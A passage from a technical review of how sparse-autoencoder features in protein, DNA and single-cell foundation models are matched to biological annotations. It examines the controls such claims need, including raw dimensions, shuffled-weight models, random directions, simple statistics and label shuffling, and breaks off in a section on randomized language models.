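# Baselines and controls for matching model features to biological annotations

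## Annotation matches and the comparisons they need

Biological foundation models are neural networks that learn from large sets of protein sequences, DNA sequences or gene activity measurements, mostly without human labels. They make useful predictions, but nobody can tell what they have learned by reading their weights. To find out, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's internal activity. The SAE splits that activity into thousands of units, called latents, and researchers look for latents that match entries in biological databases, such as zinc fingers in proteins, exons in genes or pathways in cells.

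Papers usually report how many model features match annotations. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) reported up to 2,548 matching latents in one layer of a protein model, where at most 46 of the model's own coordinates matched any annotation. How much such a count shows about the model depends on how many matches the same procedure would find elsewhere, such as in a model with scrambled weights or in a plain tally of amino acids.

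### Inputs and activation vectors

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model takes each letter, or residue, as one token. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) defines such a model as a neural network trained to estimate the probability of amino-acid sequences. ESM-2, the model used in much of the protein work, learns to predict hidden residues, about 15 percent of each training sequence, from the rest.

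Because DNA has only four letters, model designers can choose how many letters each token covers. *Prediction of soil probiotics based on foundation model representation enhancement* describes Nucleotide Transformer as mainly using six-letter chunks and Evo as using single nucleotides. Designers can also choose whether chunks overlap, which *Transformer models in genomics* (Farooq, Atito and colleagues, 2026) treats as one of the most active areas of design. Token size matters for matching because a six-letter token can straddle the end of an exon, and anyone who scores it against nucleotide labels needs a rule for such tokens.

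Single-cell models take a list of genes rather than a sequence as input, with a measure of how strongly one cell expresses each gene. Geneformer turns the list into gene tokens that encode each gene's rank, while scGPT takes the expression values as continuous numbers. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on both models.

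All of these models represent each token as a list of numbers, which every layer updates. In a transformer, the most common architecture, a layer does this partly through attention, a weighted average over the other positions, with weights that the model computes from the tokens. The numbers for a cysteine inside a zinc finger therefore differ from those for a cysteine elsewhere. The list after a given layer is called the activation vector, and each of its entries is a raw dimension. The vector has 320 entries in the smallest ESM-2, 512 in scGPT, 1,152 in the Geneformer version that Kendiukhov used and 4,096 in Evo.

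### From activations to latents

Raw dimensions tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

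$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix, adds a constant and sets every negative result to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum: every latent owns one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction in the model's activation space, and contributes that direction in proportion to its activation. Training minimizes

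$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error. The other term penalizes the sum of the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, why most implementations also fix the decoder columns at length one. Without that constraint, the SAE could shrink $z$ and stretch the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents for each token (TopK).

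Latents usually far outnumber raw dimensions. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, expand the 320 dimensions of ESM-2 into 10,240 latents, as Simon and Zou did before them. Kendiukhov expands 1,152 dimensions into 4,608 latents and keeps 32 active. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE that expands 2,560 dimensions of a 6-billion-parameter protein model into 16,384 latents, with 64 active per residue.

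The training loss does not refer to biology, so a match with a database is at least a finding. But Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE from a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of its latents, that several latents can encode nearly the same thing, and that 10 to 50 percent of latents may never activate in a badly tuned SAE. Because latents can be near-duplicates, a count of matching latents can include the same annotation many times, so it can help to know the number of distinct annotations too.

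### Scoring a latent against an annotation

A latent's activation is a number and an annotation is a yes or a no, so the analyst needs a cut-off to compare them. Simon and Zou rescale each latent to a maximum of 1 across 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, the manually reviewed part of the UniProt database. They then treat the latent as "on" above each of five cut-offs (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) and keep the cut-off that scores best.

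With TP for labelled residues where the latent is on, FP for unlabelled residues where it is on and FN for labelled residues where it is off, the standard scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \quad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Suppose 1,000 residues carry the label "zinc finger" and a latent is active at 800 residues, 600 of them labelled. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. Simon and Zou use an F1 threshold of 0.5 for a match, so this latent counts as a match for the label.

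That bar is easier to clear when the label is common. A unit that is active on every residue has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to $p$, the share of residues with the label, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. For a label on 1 percent of residues, this is about 0.02. For a label on more than a third of residues, it exceeds 0.5, and the uninformative unit counts as a match. Similarly, when Setlur and colleagues scored latents against labels for whole proteins, shuffled data gave a median F1 of about 0.5.

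Long annotations cause the opposite problem. One of Simon and Zou's latents is on at only two conserved positions in a type of enzyme domain that is hundreds of residues long. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is 0.011, so its F1 would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the latent is on anywhere inside it, which raises this latent's recall to 1. This seems sensible for latents that mark one part of a domain, but it is generous because a single active position counts as finding the whole domain.

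In the single-cell work, Kendiukhov instead takes the 20 genes on which a latent is most active and tests whether they overlap with a known gene set more than expected by chance. The latent counts as matching the set if the p-value is small, with no minimum for how well it predicts which genes belong to the set.

### What each comparison isolates

Five comparisons recur in this literature. Each swaps out a different part of the procedure and leaves the rest alone.

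| Comparison | What the researcher swaps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dimensions | The model's own coordinates for the latents | Did the SAE add anything? |
| Untrained or shuffled-weight model | Random or permuted weights for the learned ones | Did the model's training matter? |
| Random dictionary | Random directions for the learned ones | Did learning the directions matter? |
| Simple statistics | Letter counts, sequence composition or average gene activity for the activations | Did any model matter? |
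| Shuffled labels | Permuted labels or activations for the real ones | Could chance do this? |

SAE latents are easy to compare with raw dimensions. Simon and Zou rescaled the raw values to lie between 0 and 1 and passed them through a dummy SAE that leaves its input unchanged, which kept the rest of the pipeline identical. The result depends a good deal on the score and on what counts as a raw unit. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, picked the best single unit for each of 110 Swiss-Prot concepts on one set of proteins and scored it on another by AUC, the chance that a labelled residue has a higher activation than an unlabelled one. On the smallest ESM-2, Simon and Zou's latents averaged 0.845. That was above the 0.833 for coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, but below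 the 0.877 for neurons inside the feedforward blocks, which many people would also call raw units.

This is compatible with the counts of 2,548 and 46 because AUC and F1 measure different things. Suppose a label covers 1 percent of residues, and a unit is on at 80 percent of the labelled residues and 10 percent of the others. Its AUC is 0.85, but its precision is only 0.07, because there are so many unlabelled residues, and its F1 is 0.14. So a raw dimension can carry much of the information about a concept and still fall far below an F1 of 0.5. The SAE's higher count comes largely from its features switching on and off more cleanly, and from having more features.

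Two common controls for the model's training are an untrained model and a shuffled-weight model. The untrained model has the same architecture, with weights at their random starting values. The shuffled-weight model is a trained model with the values permuted within each weight matrix, which preserves their distribution but destroys what the model learned. Both still carry information about their input, since even a random network passes on the identity of the token at each position. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs on randomized language models often scored about as interpretable as SAEs on trained ones.

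To build a permutation null, the analyst scores the real data, then shuffles the labels and rescores many times. If $b$ of $n$ shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the usual permutation p-value is $(b+1)/(n+1)$. Setlur and colleagues shuffle a latent's on-off pattern 100 times within each protein, which preserves the number of active residues in each protein but randomizes their positions. Any search done on the real data has to be repeated on every shuffled copy. For example, if an analyst keeps the best of five cut-offs on the real data but not on the shuffled copies, the null scores will be too low. Setlur and colleagues also point out that a p-value measures distance from the null, not how well the annotation predicts the latent, so a small p-value doesn't guarantee a strong match.

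A latent that passes one of these comparisons can easily fail another. For example, a latent that is active at every cysteine matches the zinc-finger label far more often than it matches shuffled labels, because zinc fingers are rich in cysteine. It may also beat every raw dimension if no single coordinate isolates cysteine. But a model with shuffled weights is likely to have the same latent. Simon and Zou found hundreds of latents for individual amino acids after shuffling, though none for the Swiss-Prot concepts. Searching the sequence for the letter C would match the label equally well without a model.

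A latent can also beat the shuffled-weight model but lose to simple statistics. This might happen if it tracks the local mix of amino acids or nucleotides, which scrambled weights could garble but a sliding window recovers by counting. Or the trained model may represent a concept so clearly that many directions through its activations pick it up. The match then depends on the model's training but not on the SAE's, and only a random dictionary would reveal this. Simple statistics can be the most damaging of the five comparisons. Kendiukhov cites a companion study in which trivial gene-level baselines did better than the attention scores of Geneformer and scGPT, which other researchers had hoped would reveal gene regulation.

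### Where the comparisons come from

These methods have precedents in work on images and text. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched single units of image-recognition networks with labelled visual concepts such as "lamp" or "wheel". They counted a unit as active for the top 0.5 percent of its activations, and accepted it as a detector if the overlap between its active area and the labelled pixels, divided by their union, exceeded 0.04. That equals an F1 of about 0.08, far below the threshold used in protein work. They then rotated a layer of 256 units at random. Rotation loses no information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, so the units' own axes matched the concepts better than random directions did. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), retrained the upper layers on top of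 a rotated layer and reached 51.7 percent accuracy, against 51.9 percent without the rotation.

Randomized models became a standard check a year later. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the pixels behind a network's decision. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels, to see whether the highlights changed. Randomizing the weights made almost no difference for some methods, including Guided Backpropagation. They also made a version of the simple-statistics comparison, showing that an edge detector, which needs neither a model nor training data, produces strikingly similar pictures.

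In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label such as part of speech from a language model's activations. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so a probe can only predict the tags by memorizing them. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random tags. A more flexible probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its high accuracy on real parts of speech was much weaker evidence about the model.

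They also showed that comparing against an untrained network and comparing against random tags can lead to different conclusions. A linear probe on the upper layer of the language model ELMo reached 96.6 percent accuracy, barely above the 96.3 percent it reached on an untrained network. By that comparison, ELMo's training contributed almost nothing. But the gap in accuracy between real and random tags was 31.4 points for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on ELMo relied less on recognizing individual words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the random-tag control because a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it nearly perfectly, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

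Matching single latents to annotations uses no flexible probe, so the risk of memorizing the annotations is lower. The main source of error is the size of the pool the analyst searches, because a larger pool produces more matches by chance.

### Searching through thousands of units

Suppose that every unit is useless and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the bar by luck. If the units are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ passes is $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N$. That is about 3 percent for 320 raw dimensions and about 64 percent for 10,240 latents. The chance is higher for the latents only because there are 32 times as many of them.

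Real searches are larger because the analyst also tries many annotations. Simon and Zou used 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. If each pair of unit and concept has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching by luck, we should expect about 14 false matches from the raw dimensions and about 443 from the latents. These expected numbers hold whether or not the units are independent, but the 64 percent chance of at least one false match assumes independence. Latents often duplicate one another, so false matches would tend to cluster, and the chance of getting any would be lower.

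Setlur and colleagues and Kendiukhov both apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for long lists of p-values. It controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $k/m$ times the target rate, and accepts everything up to that rank. At a target of 5 percent, false positives should make up no more than about 5 percent of the accepted latents on average. With 100 shuffles, the formula above cannot give a p-value below 1/101, so at the same target the procedure accepts either none of 10,240 latents or at least 2,028.

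The other fix is a held-out test set. Simon and Zou split their 50,000 proteins in half. They chose the cut-offs on one half and listed every pair of latent and concept with an F1 above 0.5. They then rescored those pairs on the other half and counted only the ones that passed again. This works well against chance matches. In the toy example, if the halves are independent, a useless pair has a one in 100 million chance of passing both times, and the expected number of false matches falls from 443 to about 0.04.

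A random split can put closely related proteins on both sides, so a latent that responds to one protein family can pass twice on nearly the same evidence. Setlur and colleagues reduce this problem within their sample by grouping Swiss-Prot sequences at 30 percent identity and drawing at most one protein from each group. Hinjos and Urcelay guard against a related shortcut by taking labelled and unlabelled residues from the same proteins, so that recognizing the whole protein does not help tell them apart.

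Testing on held-out proteins does not remove confounds, because the cysteine latent is as good a stand-in for zinc fingers in the second half of the data as in the first. It also does not remove the advantage of a larger set of latents. Among 10,240 arbitrary directions in a 320-dimensional space, some will happen to lie close to whatever direction the model uses for zinc fingers. This alignment is a real property of those directions, so it will persist on new proteins. To find out how many matches arise this way, a researcher has to score an equally large set of random directions on the same activations.

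## Protein features compared with neurons and shuffled weights

Simon and Zou made two of the five comparisons. They compared their latents with the raw dimensions of ESM-2, which they call neurons, and with latents from a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Several later protein studies reused or built on their scoring, usually with fewer controls, so the details of the original matter for those studies too.

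### How the counts came about

The model is the smallest ESM-2, with 8 million parameters and six layers. Simon and Zou ran 5 million random proteins from ESM-2's own training collection through it and recorded the activation vectors after each layer. For every layer, they trained 20 SAEs with different learning rates and sparsity penalties and kept the one whose latents best matched Swiss-Prot concepts. To measure the match, they took the highest F1 that any latent reached on each concept and averaged these scores across concepts. They did this on a fifth of the validation proteins, where 135 concepts were common enough to score.

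Each SAE in the published comparison is the best of 20 on the measure that the comparison uses. The 25,000 test proteins were not used to choose it, so luck in the selection should not inflate the test results. But a typical SAE would do somewhat worse than these tuned ones, while raw dimensions have no settings to tune.

The 433 concepts range from single active-site residues and disulfide bonds to whole domains. A concept qualified if the 25,000 validation proteins contained more than 10 separate instances of it or more than 1,500 residues with the label. Some concepts may therefore rest on about a dozen examples in each half of the data. The preprint of November 2024 gives these results for units that passed an F1 of 0.5 in both halves:

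| | SAE latents | Raw dimensions | SAE latents, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matching units (highest layer) | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Share of units | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| Concepts matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |
| Share of the 433 concepts | 33% | 3.5% | 0% |
| SAEs trained per layer | 20 | none | 6 |

### What a latent has to do to match

The F1 score used for these counts combines precision per residue with recall per domain. Simon and Zou adopted this rule because of the two-position latent, which marks tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The latent activated on the domain in all 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set and nowhere else, so counting recall per domain raises its recall from 0.011 to 1.0 and its F1 to 1.0.

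The rule suits this latent, but it makes high recall easy for other latents to reach. Suppose a latent is on at a random 1 percent of all residues. The chance that it hits a 300-residue domain at least once is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. Its domain recall is then about 0.95, although its ordinary recall is 0.01, and only its low precision keeps it from matching.

With precision $P$ and recall $R$, F1 exceeds 0.5 when

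$$P > \frac{R}{4R-1}.$$

At $R = 1$ this means a precision above one third, so for long domains the test is in effect whether more than a third of the latent's active residues lie inside the label. A unit that is always on has a recall of 1 with or without domain-level recall, so it would match only labels that cover more than a third of all residues. Few Swiss-Prot labels cover that much, so it is unlikely that many of the 2,548 matches come from such units.

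The one-third rule matters more inside a single protein family. Some of the matched concepts are parts of one enzyme, such as "uridylyltransferase" and "uridylyl-removing", which mark two regions of the bacterial protein GlnD. A latent could be on along the whole length of such a protein and off in all others. If a labelled region makes up 40 percent of the protein, the latent has a precision of 0.4, a domain recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57. It counts as a match for the region, although it only recognizes the protein. If two regions make up 40 percent each, it matches both.

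Simon and Zou's examples include a milder version of this. Three latents match the label for TonB-dependent receptor beta barrels, which are barrel-shaped proteins that import nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. Their F1 scores are 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, and each latent adds one to the total. The first is specific to these receptors, while the other two respond to beta barrels more broadly. If the lowest-scoring latent has a recall near 1, its precision is about 0.44, so more than half of its active residues lie outside the label.

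Missing labels in the database, by contrast, make precision look worse than it is, for latents and raw dimensions alike, because a correct activation on an unlabeled protein counts as a false positive. For example, one latent activates at a single conserved position in the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active on one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but InterPro, a database that assigns families and domains from sequence signatures, lists the motif there.

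Reviewers of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, remarked that simpler tools such as BLAST, which searches for similar sequences, could probably have supplied the annotations in this example. They were asking how useful the latents are in practice. But if a sequence search finds the same domains, the match count alone cannot show that ESM-2 represents anything beyond sequence similarity. Simon and Zou did not score a sequence-search baseline.

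### Latents against raw dimensions

Latents that match annotations outnumber raw dimensions that do by 55 to 1, but there are 32 times as many latents overall. The match rate is 25 percent for latents and 14 percent for raw dimensions, a ratio of less than 2. The 25 percent is also a favourable figure because it comes from the best layer. Simon and Zou mention elsewhere that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20 percent of latents across layers.

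Concept coverage is more informative because near-duplicate latents cannot raise it. The latents matched 143 concepts, while the raw dimensions matched 15. The raw dimensions matched some broad categories, such as protein kinase domains, ABC transporter domains and disordered regions. Only latents matched narrower concepts such as RING-type zinc fingers, the DEAD-box motif and the targeting sequences that send proteins to mitochondria. If the highest counts come from the same layer, there are about 18 matching latents per matched concept, compared with about 3 matching raw dimensions.

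Coverage still favours the larger pool, since each concept gets the best of 10,240 candidates instead of the best of 320. One could correct for this by drawing 320 latents at random and counting the concepts they cover, but the published totals don't determine that count. Suppose each matching latent matches one concept. If the 2,548 matching latents are spread evenly over the 143 concepts, 320 random latents would cover about 62 concepts on average. If one concept accounts for almost all of the matching latents and every other concept has a single one, 320 random latents would cover about 5. The raw dimensions cover 15, so the totals don't show which would cover more after the correction. The existing scores would be enough to calculate this.

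Comparing equal numbers of directions may not be the right standard, however. If a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a method that lists only 320 directions will miss most of them, and SAEs are designed to list more. Correcting for the number of directions therefore arguably removes the advantage being tested. A comparison that avoids this problem keeps all 10,240 directions but sets them randomly and keeps them fixed, which Simon and Zou did not try.

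Simon and Zou's way of applying cut-offs to the raw dimensions probably also missed some matches. They mapped each dimension's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1, then applied the same five cut-offs they used for latents. A latent is zero most of the time and positive when active, so cut-offs at fixed fractions of its maximum divide its active range sensibly. A raw dimension takes both positive and negative values and is almost never exactly zero.

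Suppose a raw dimension follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and runs from −5 to 5. With a cut-off of 0 or 0.15, it is on for almost every residue. At 0.5 it is on for half of them, at 0.6 for 16 percent and at 0.8 for about 0.1 percent. Marking a concept that covers 1 percent of residues would take a cut-off of about 0.73, and none of the available cut-offs is close to that. A single extreme value makes this worse by stretching the scale and squeezing the other values together.

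The cut-offs also count a feature as "on" only when its value is above them, so a raw dimension that drops sharply at zinc fingers can't match, even though it is as informative as one that rises. This rule doesn't disadvantage latents, since they can't go below zero. A fairer test would try both signs and set the cut-offs by percentile. Bau and colleagues used a similar percentile cut-off for image networks, taking the top 0.5 percent of each unit's activations.

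With better cut-offs for the raw dimensions, the gap in F1 would probably be smaller than the published one. Hinjos and Urcelay compared latents with the raw coordinates of the same model by AUC, which needs no cut-off, and the latents led by only about 0.01. But AUC is less sensitive than F1 to low precision, so I doubt that better cut-offs would raise the number of concepts matched by raw dimensions from 15 to anything like 143.

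### What the shuffled weights rule out

In the other control, Simon and Zou repeated the training, selection and scoring on the model with shuffled weights, and no latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

The SAEs trained on the shuffled model still had hundreds of latents for single amino acids, which shows that they learned at least something. If training had failed, finding zero matches would be uninformative.

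The score is strict in one respect. Its per-residue precision is good at screening out detectors of a single amino acid, which domain-level recall does not exclude. For example, the concepts that ESM-2's real latents matched include proline-rich stretches. A plain proline detector would find every such stretch, for a domain recall of 1, but it would fail on precision because most prolines lie elsewhere.

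The search for good settings trained 20 SAEs per layer for the real model and 6 for the shuffled one, but this difference matters little. If the scores of SAEs with different settings follow a bell curve, the best of 20 should be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average and the best of 6 about 1.3. An advantage of 0.6 standard deviations could matter if the two models had similar results, but it seems unlikely to explain 2,548 matches for the real model and none for the shuffled one.

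The range of settings is a bigger concern than the number of settings. Simon and Zou narrowed the range in early experiments, using measures such as how well ESM-2 still predicts residues when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations. Settings that suit the trained model may not suit a shuffled one, because shuffling can change the size of the activations. If the activations shrink tenfold, the squared reconstruction error shrinks a hundredfold but the sparsity penalty shrinks only tenfold, so the same penalty setting counts ten times as much relative to the reconstruction error.

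Reconstructions from the six chosen SAEs on the real model preserve between 98.4 and 100 percent of ESM-2's predictive performance, on a scale where blanking out the layer counts as zero. That scale makes little sense for a shuffled model, which predicts badly to begin with, but reconstruction error relative to the variance of the activations would show whether the SAEs fitted it about as well. Without that measurement, poor fit could partly explain why the shuffled model's features matched no concepts, though I would be surprised if SAEs with a good fit matched more than a few.

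I therefore think it is fairly well established that the matches depend on ESM-2's training. The control doesn't show which part of the training matters, because shuffling destroys everything the model learned, including which amino acids tend to sit next to each other, which sequences belong to the same family, and anything it had learned about folding or function. A model that had only memorized common sequence fragments would also beat its shuffled copy. An SAE trained directly on short windows of sequence, without a language model, would be a much stricter baseline.

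Simon and Zou have some evidence that doesn't depend on labels. In collagen, every third residue is a glycine, and three latents are active on glycines in such repeats. They took a short sequence with one glycine and hid the residue three places after it. When they raised the activations of the three latents at the visible glycine, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position too. Latents that mark glycine in general, with F1 scores of up to 0.995, affected only the position where they were changed.

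This test distinguishes latents that an amino-acid label would group together. A shuffled model may well contain the general glycine detector, but there is no reason to expect it to contain one that affects predictions three residues ahead. Simon and Zou chose the test partly because the outcome is easy to measure. It covers only three latents and a few short sequences, so its result can't be generalized to the thousands of latents that match domains.

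### Family detectors and comparisons by rating

A second study supports the concern that a latent may detect a whole protein family and match a region only as a by-product. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained TopK SAEs on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. For each latent, they found the protein that activated it most and looked up that protein's family in InterPro. They then tested whether the latent could identify other members of the family, and called it family-specific if its F1 exceeded 0.7 on held-out proteins.

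This test is stricter than the Swiss-Prot one because the threshold is higher and each latent gets one candidate family instead of a choice of 433 concepts. Adams and colleagues also grouped the proteins at 30 percent sequence identity before splitting them, which guards against near-copies appearing in different splits.

A large subset of latents passed. One of them is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down antibiotics, but only weakly active on similar helices in other proteins, so "helix" would be the wrong label for it. The number of family-specific latents rose when Adams and colleagues allowed fewer active latents per residue or trained a larger SAE, and it peaked in the early to middle layers. This number therefore depends partly on the SAE's settings, as the Swiss-Prot count does.

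Their February 2025 preprint includes no untrained or shuffled-weight model. It compares SAE latents with raw activations using linear probes, which predict a property from all dimensions together. On four tasks, probes on SAE latents did about as well as probes on ESM-2's own activations, and on secondary structure they did better in most layers. These results show that the SAE keeps most of the useful information, but they provide little evidence about single units, because a probe can recover a concept that no single raw dimension isolates.

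The probes did suggest some good simple baselines. The layer 24 probe for heat resistance relied mostly on latents for individual amino acids, with positive weights for arginine, tyrosine and leucine and negative ones for glutamine, aspartic acid and threonine. Simon and Zou found such latents in a model with shuffled weights, so counting amino acids might predict heat resistance almost as well.

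In layer 4, the top latent for predicting helices was a proline detector. Prolines disrupt helices and often sit at their ends, so the latent has some predictive value without representing helices. The top latent for disordered regions was active at the start of the protein chain, where disorder is common. A rule based only on a residue's position in the chain would pick up the same correlation. Adams and colleagues recognize both as weak or spurious correlations, which they found by reading the probe's weights. If the scores had passed the threshold for a match, a table of matches would have listed both latents without showing this problem.

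Adams and colleagues later published the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference. According to Deep Paper, an unsigned website of paper summaries, the published version adds a blinded comparison in which raters judged roughly 80 percent of SAE latents interpretable but very few raw neurons. The site also describes a steering test in which sequences changed less when the researchers steered family-specific latents than when they steered random ones. If this account is accurate, the blinded comparison is good evidence that the SAE helps human readers, and blinding addresses the risk that raters favour units they expect to be interpretable. The random latents were still learned by the same SAE, so the steering test does not replace a comparison with random directions or an untrained model.

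In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also found that the features of every SAE they trained were more interpretable than ESM-2's neurons. The same was true of their transcoders, a variant that learns to predict the output of part of a model from its input.

Their labels came partly from a language model. MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* reports that the team had Claude compare each unit's activity with known facts about the proteins, such as family, function and location in the cell, and then describe the unit in plain English. In the article's example, 480 neurons are expanded to about 20,000 units. The units most often encoded protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes, which fits what Adams and colleagues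 saw.

Simon and Zou also had Claude describe about 1,200 latents and then predict from each description how strongly new proteins would activate the latent. The median correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.72. This does not replicate the Swiss-Prot counts, because across latents, the accuracy of the predictions was almost unrelated to how well the latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept (correlation 0.11). Claude also had each protein's name, family and functional notes, so a latent that merely tracks a family should be among the easiest to describe.

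Latents have now scored higher than raw dimensions on F1 and language-model description, and apparently in blinded human ratings. I think that settles the direction of the difference, though not its size. Neither the language-model nor the human ratings show whether ESM-2's training matters. This gap is important because automated ratings have often failed to distinguish trained language models from randomized ones.

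### The same test on a larger model

The PREreview reviewers also asked why Simon and Zou had studied only the smallest ESM-2. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the Swiss-Prot test to the 3-billion-parameter version, whose representations ESMFold uses to predict protein structure. They kept domain-level recall and the F1 threshold of 0.5, and scored 476 concepts on about 31 million residues.

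They compared two kinds of SAE, both with 20,480 latents and 100 active per residue. One was a standard TopK SAE. The other was a Matryoshka SAE, which arranges its latents in nested groups and trains each group to rebuild the activations without the later latents, so the early latents tend to capture broad patterns. The table shows how many concepts had at least one matching latent, overall and for the main types of concept.

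| Type of concept | Total | 3B, Matryoshka | 3B, TopK | 8M, Matryoshka | 8M, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 193 | 195 | 50 | 72 |
| Regions | 55 | 19 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Motifs | 37 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Targeting peptides | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| All concepts | 476 | 233 | 233 | 72 | 95 |

The larger model covers 49 percent of the concepts and the smaller one 15 to 20 percent. Almost 90 percent of the extra concepts are domains, the labels for which domain-level recall is most lenient and which a family detector can most easily match by accident. Short motifs require a latent to be active in the right place, and the larger model covers only 5 or 6 of the 37, compared with 2 or 3 for the smaller one. The larger model may mainly recognize more families, and the published breakdown can't be used to distinguish this from better knowledge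 of the domains themselves.

The number of matching latent-concept pairs varies much more than coverage. On the small model, the TopK SAE produced 844 pairs, about three times the Matryoshka SAE's 287, while coverage differed by only about a third. Simon and Zou found 2,548 matching latents on the 8-million-parameter model, close to the 2,677 pairs Parsan and colleagues found with the Matryoshka SAE on a model 375 times as large. Although one figure counts latents and the other counts pairs, their similarity is a good reason not to compare models by match totals.

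Coverage can also depend on the SAE's settings. On the same 8-million-parameter model, Simon and Zou covered 33 percent of their concepts, well above the 15 to 20 percent that Parsan and colleagues report. The lists of concepts differ, and Simon and Zou's figure is a maximum over layers, so the two are only roughly comparable. But the number of latents the SAE may use could plausibly explain a real difference. The small model's activation vector has just 320 entries, so an SAE that may use 100 latents can rebuild it fairly easily without finding clean directions, whereas in the large model 100 latents have to account for 2,560 entries.

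Simon and Zou had also selected their SAEs for concept matching. The larger model's lead over their 33 percent is 16 percentage points, about half its lead in Parsan and colleagues' own comparison. I would still bet that the larger model is better here, because it scored higher on about 400 of the 476 concepts and the average gain in F1 was 0.25. It is unclear how much better it is without SAEs tuned separately for each model.

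The Swiss-Prot rerun varies only model size and SAE type. It has no baselines using raw dimensions, shuffled weights or random directions, and Parsan and colleagues do not describe a held-out half for the concept scores. The missing raw-dimension baseline could matter more here than in the small model, because there are eight times as many raw dimensions that could match a concept.

The most useful additional control would be a shuffled version of the large model. The two sizes differ in width and depth as well as in what they learned, and a longer activation vector gives an SAE more dimensions to draw features from, even when the weights are shuffled. Until someone runs that control, the claim that the 233 concepts depend on training rests on Simon and Zou's finding of zero concepts in the smallest model with shuffled weights.

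## Untrained language models whose features score as interpretable

Simon and Zou found no latent in their shuffled ESM-2 that matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Randomized language models have done much better on a different score, based on another language model's descriptions of the latents. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and in many settings the descriptions scored about as well as those of a trained model's latents. The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its revised title is about the metrics rather than the SAEs.

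Simon and Zou, and Gujral and colleagues, also used a language model to describe protein latents, so the result is directly relevant to that part of their work. How relevant it is to counts of annotation matches depends on the annotations.

### Five versions of each model

The experiment uses Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released weights saved throughout training, including the initial weights. Heap and colleagues took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each.

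| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, same mean and variance as the learned ones | Random, same mean and variance as the learned ones |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Learned | Random, same mean and variance as the learned ones |
| Step 0 | Original starting values | Original starting values |
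| Control | New random vector at every occurrence of a token | Learned |

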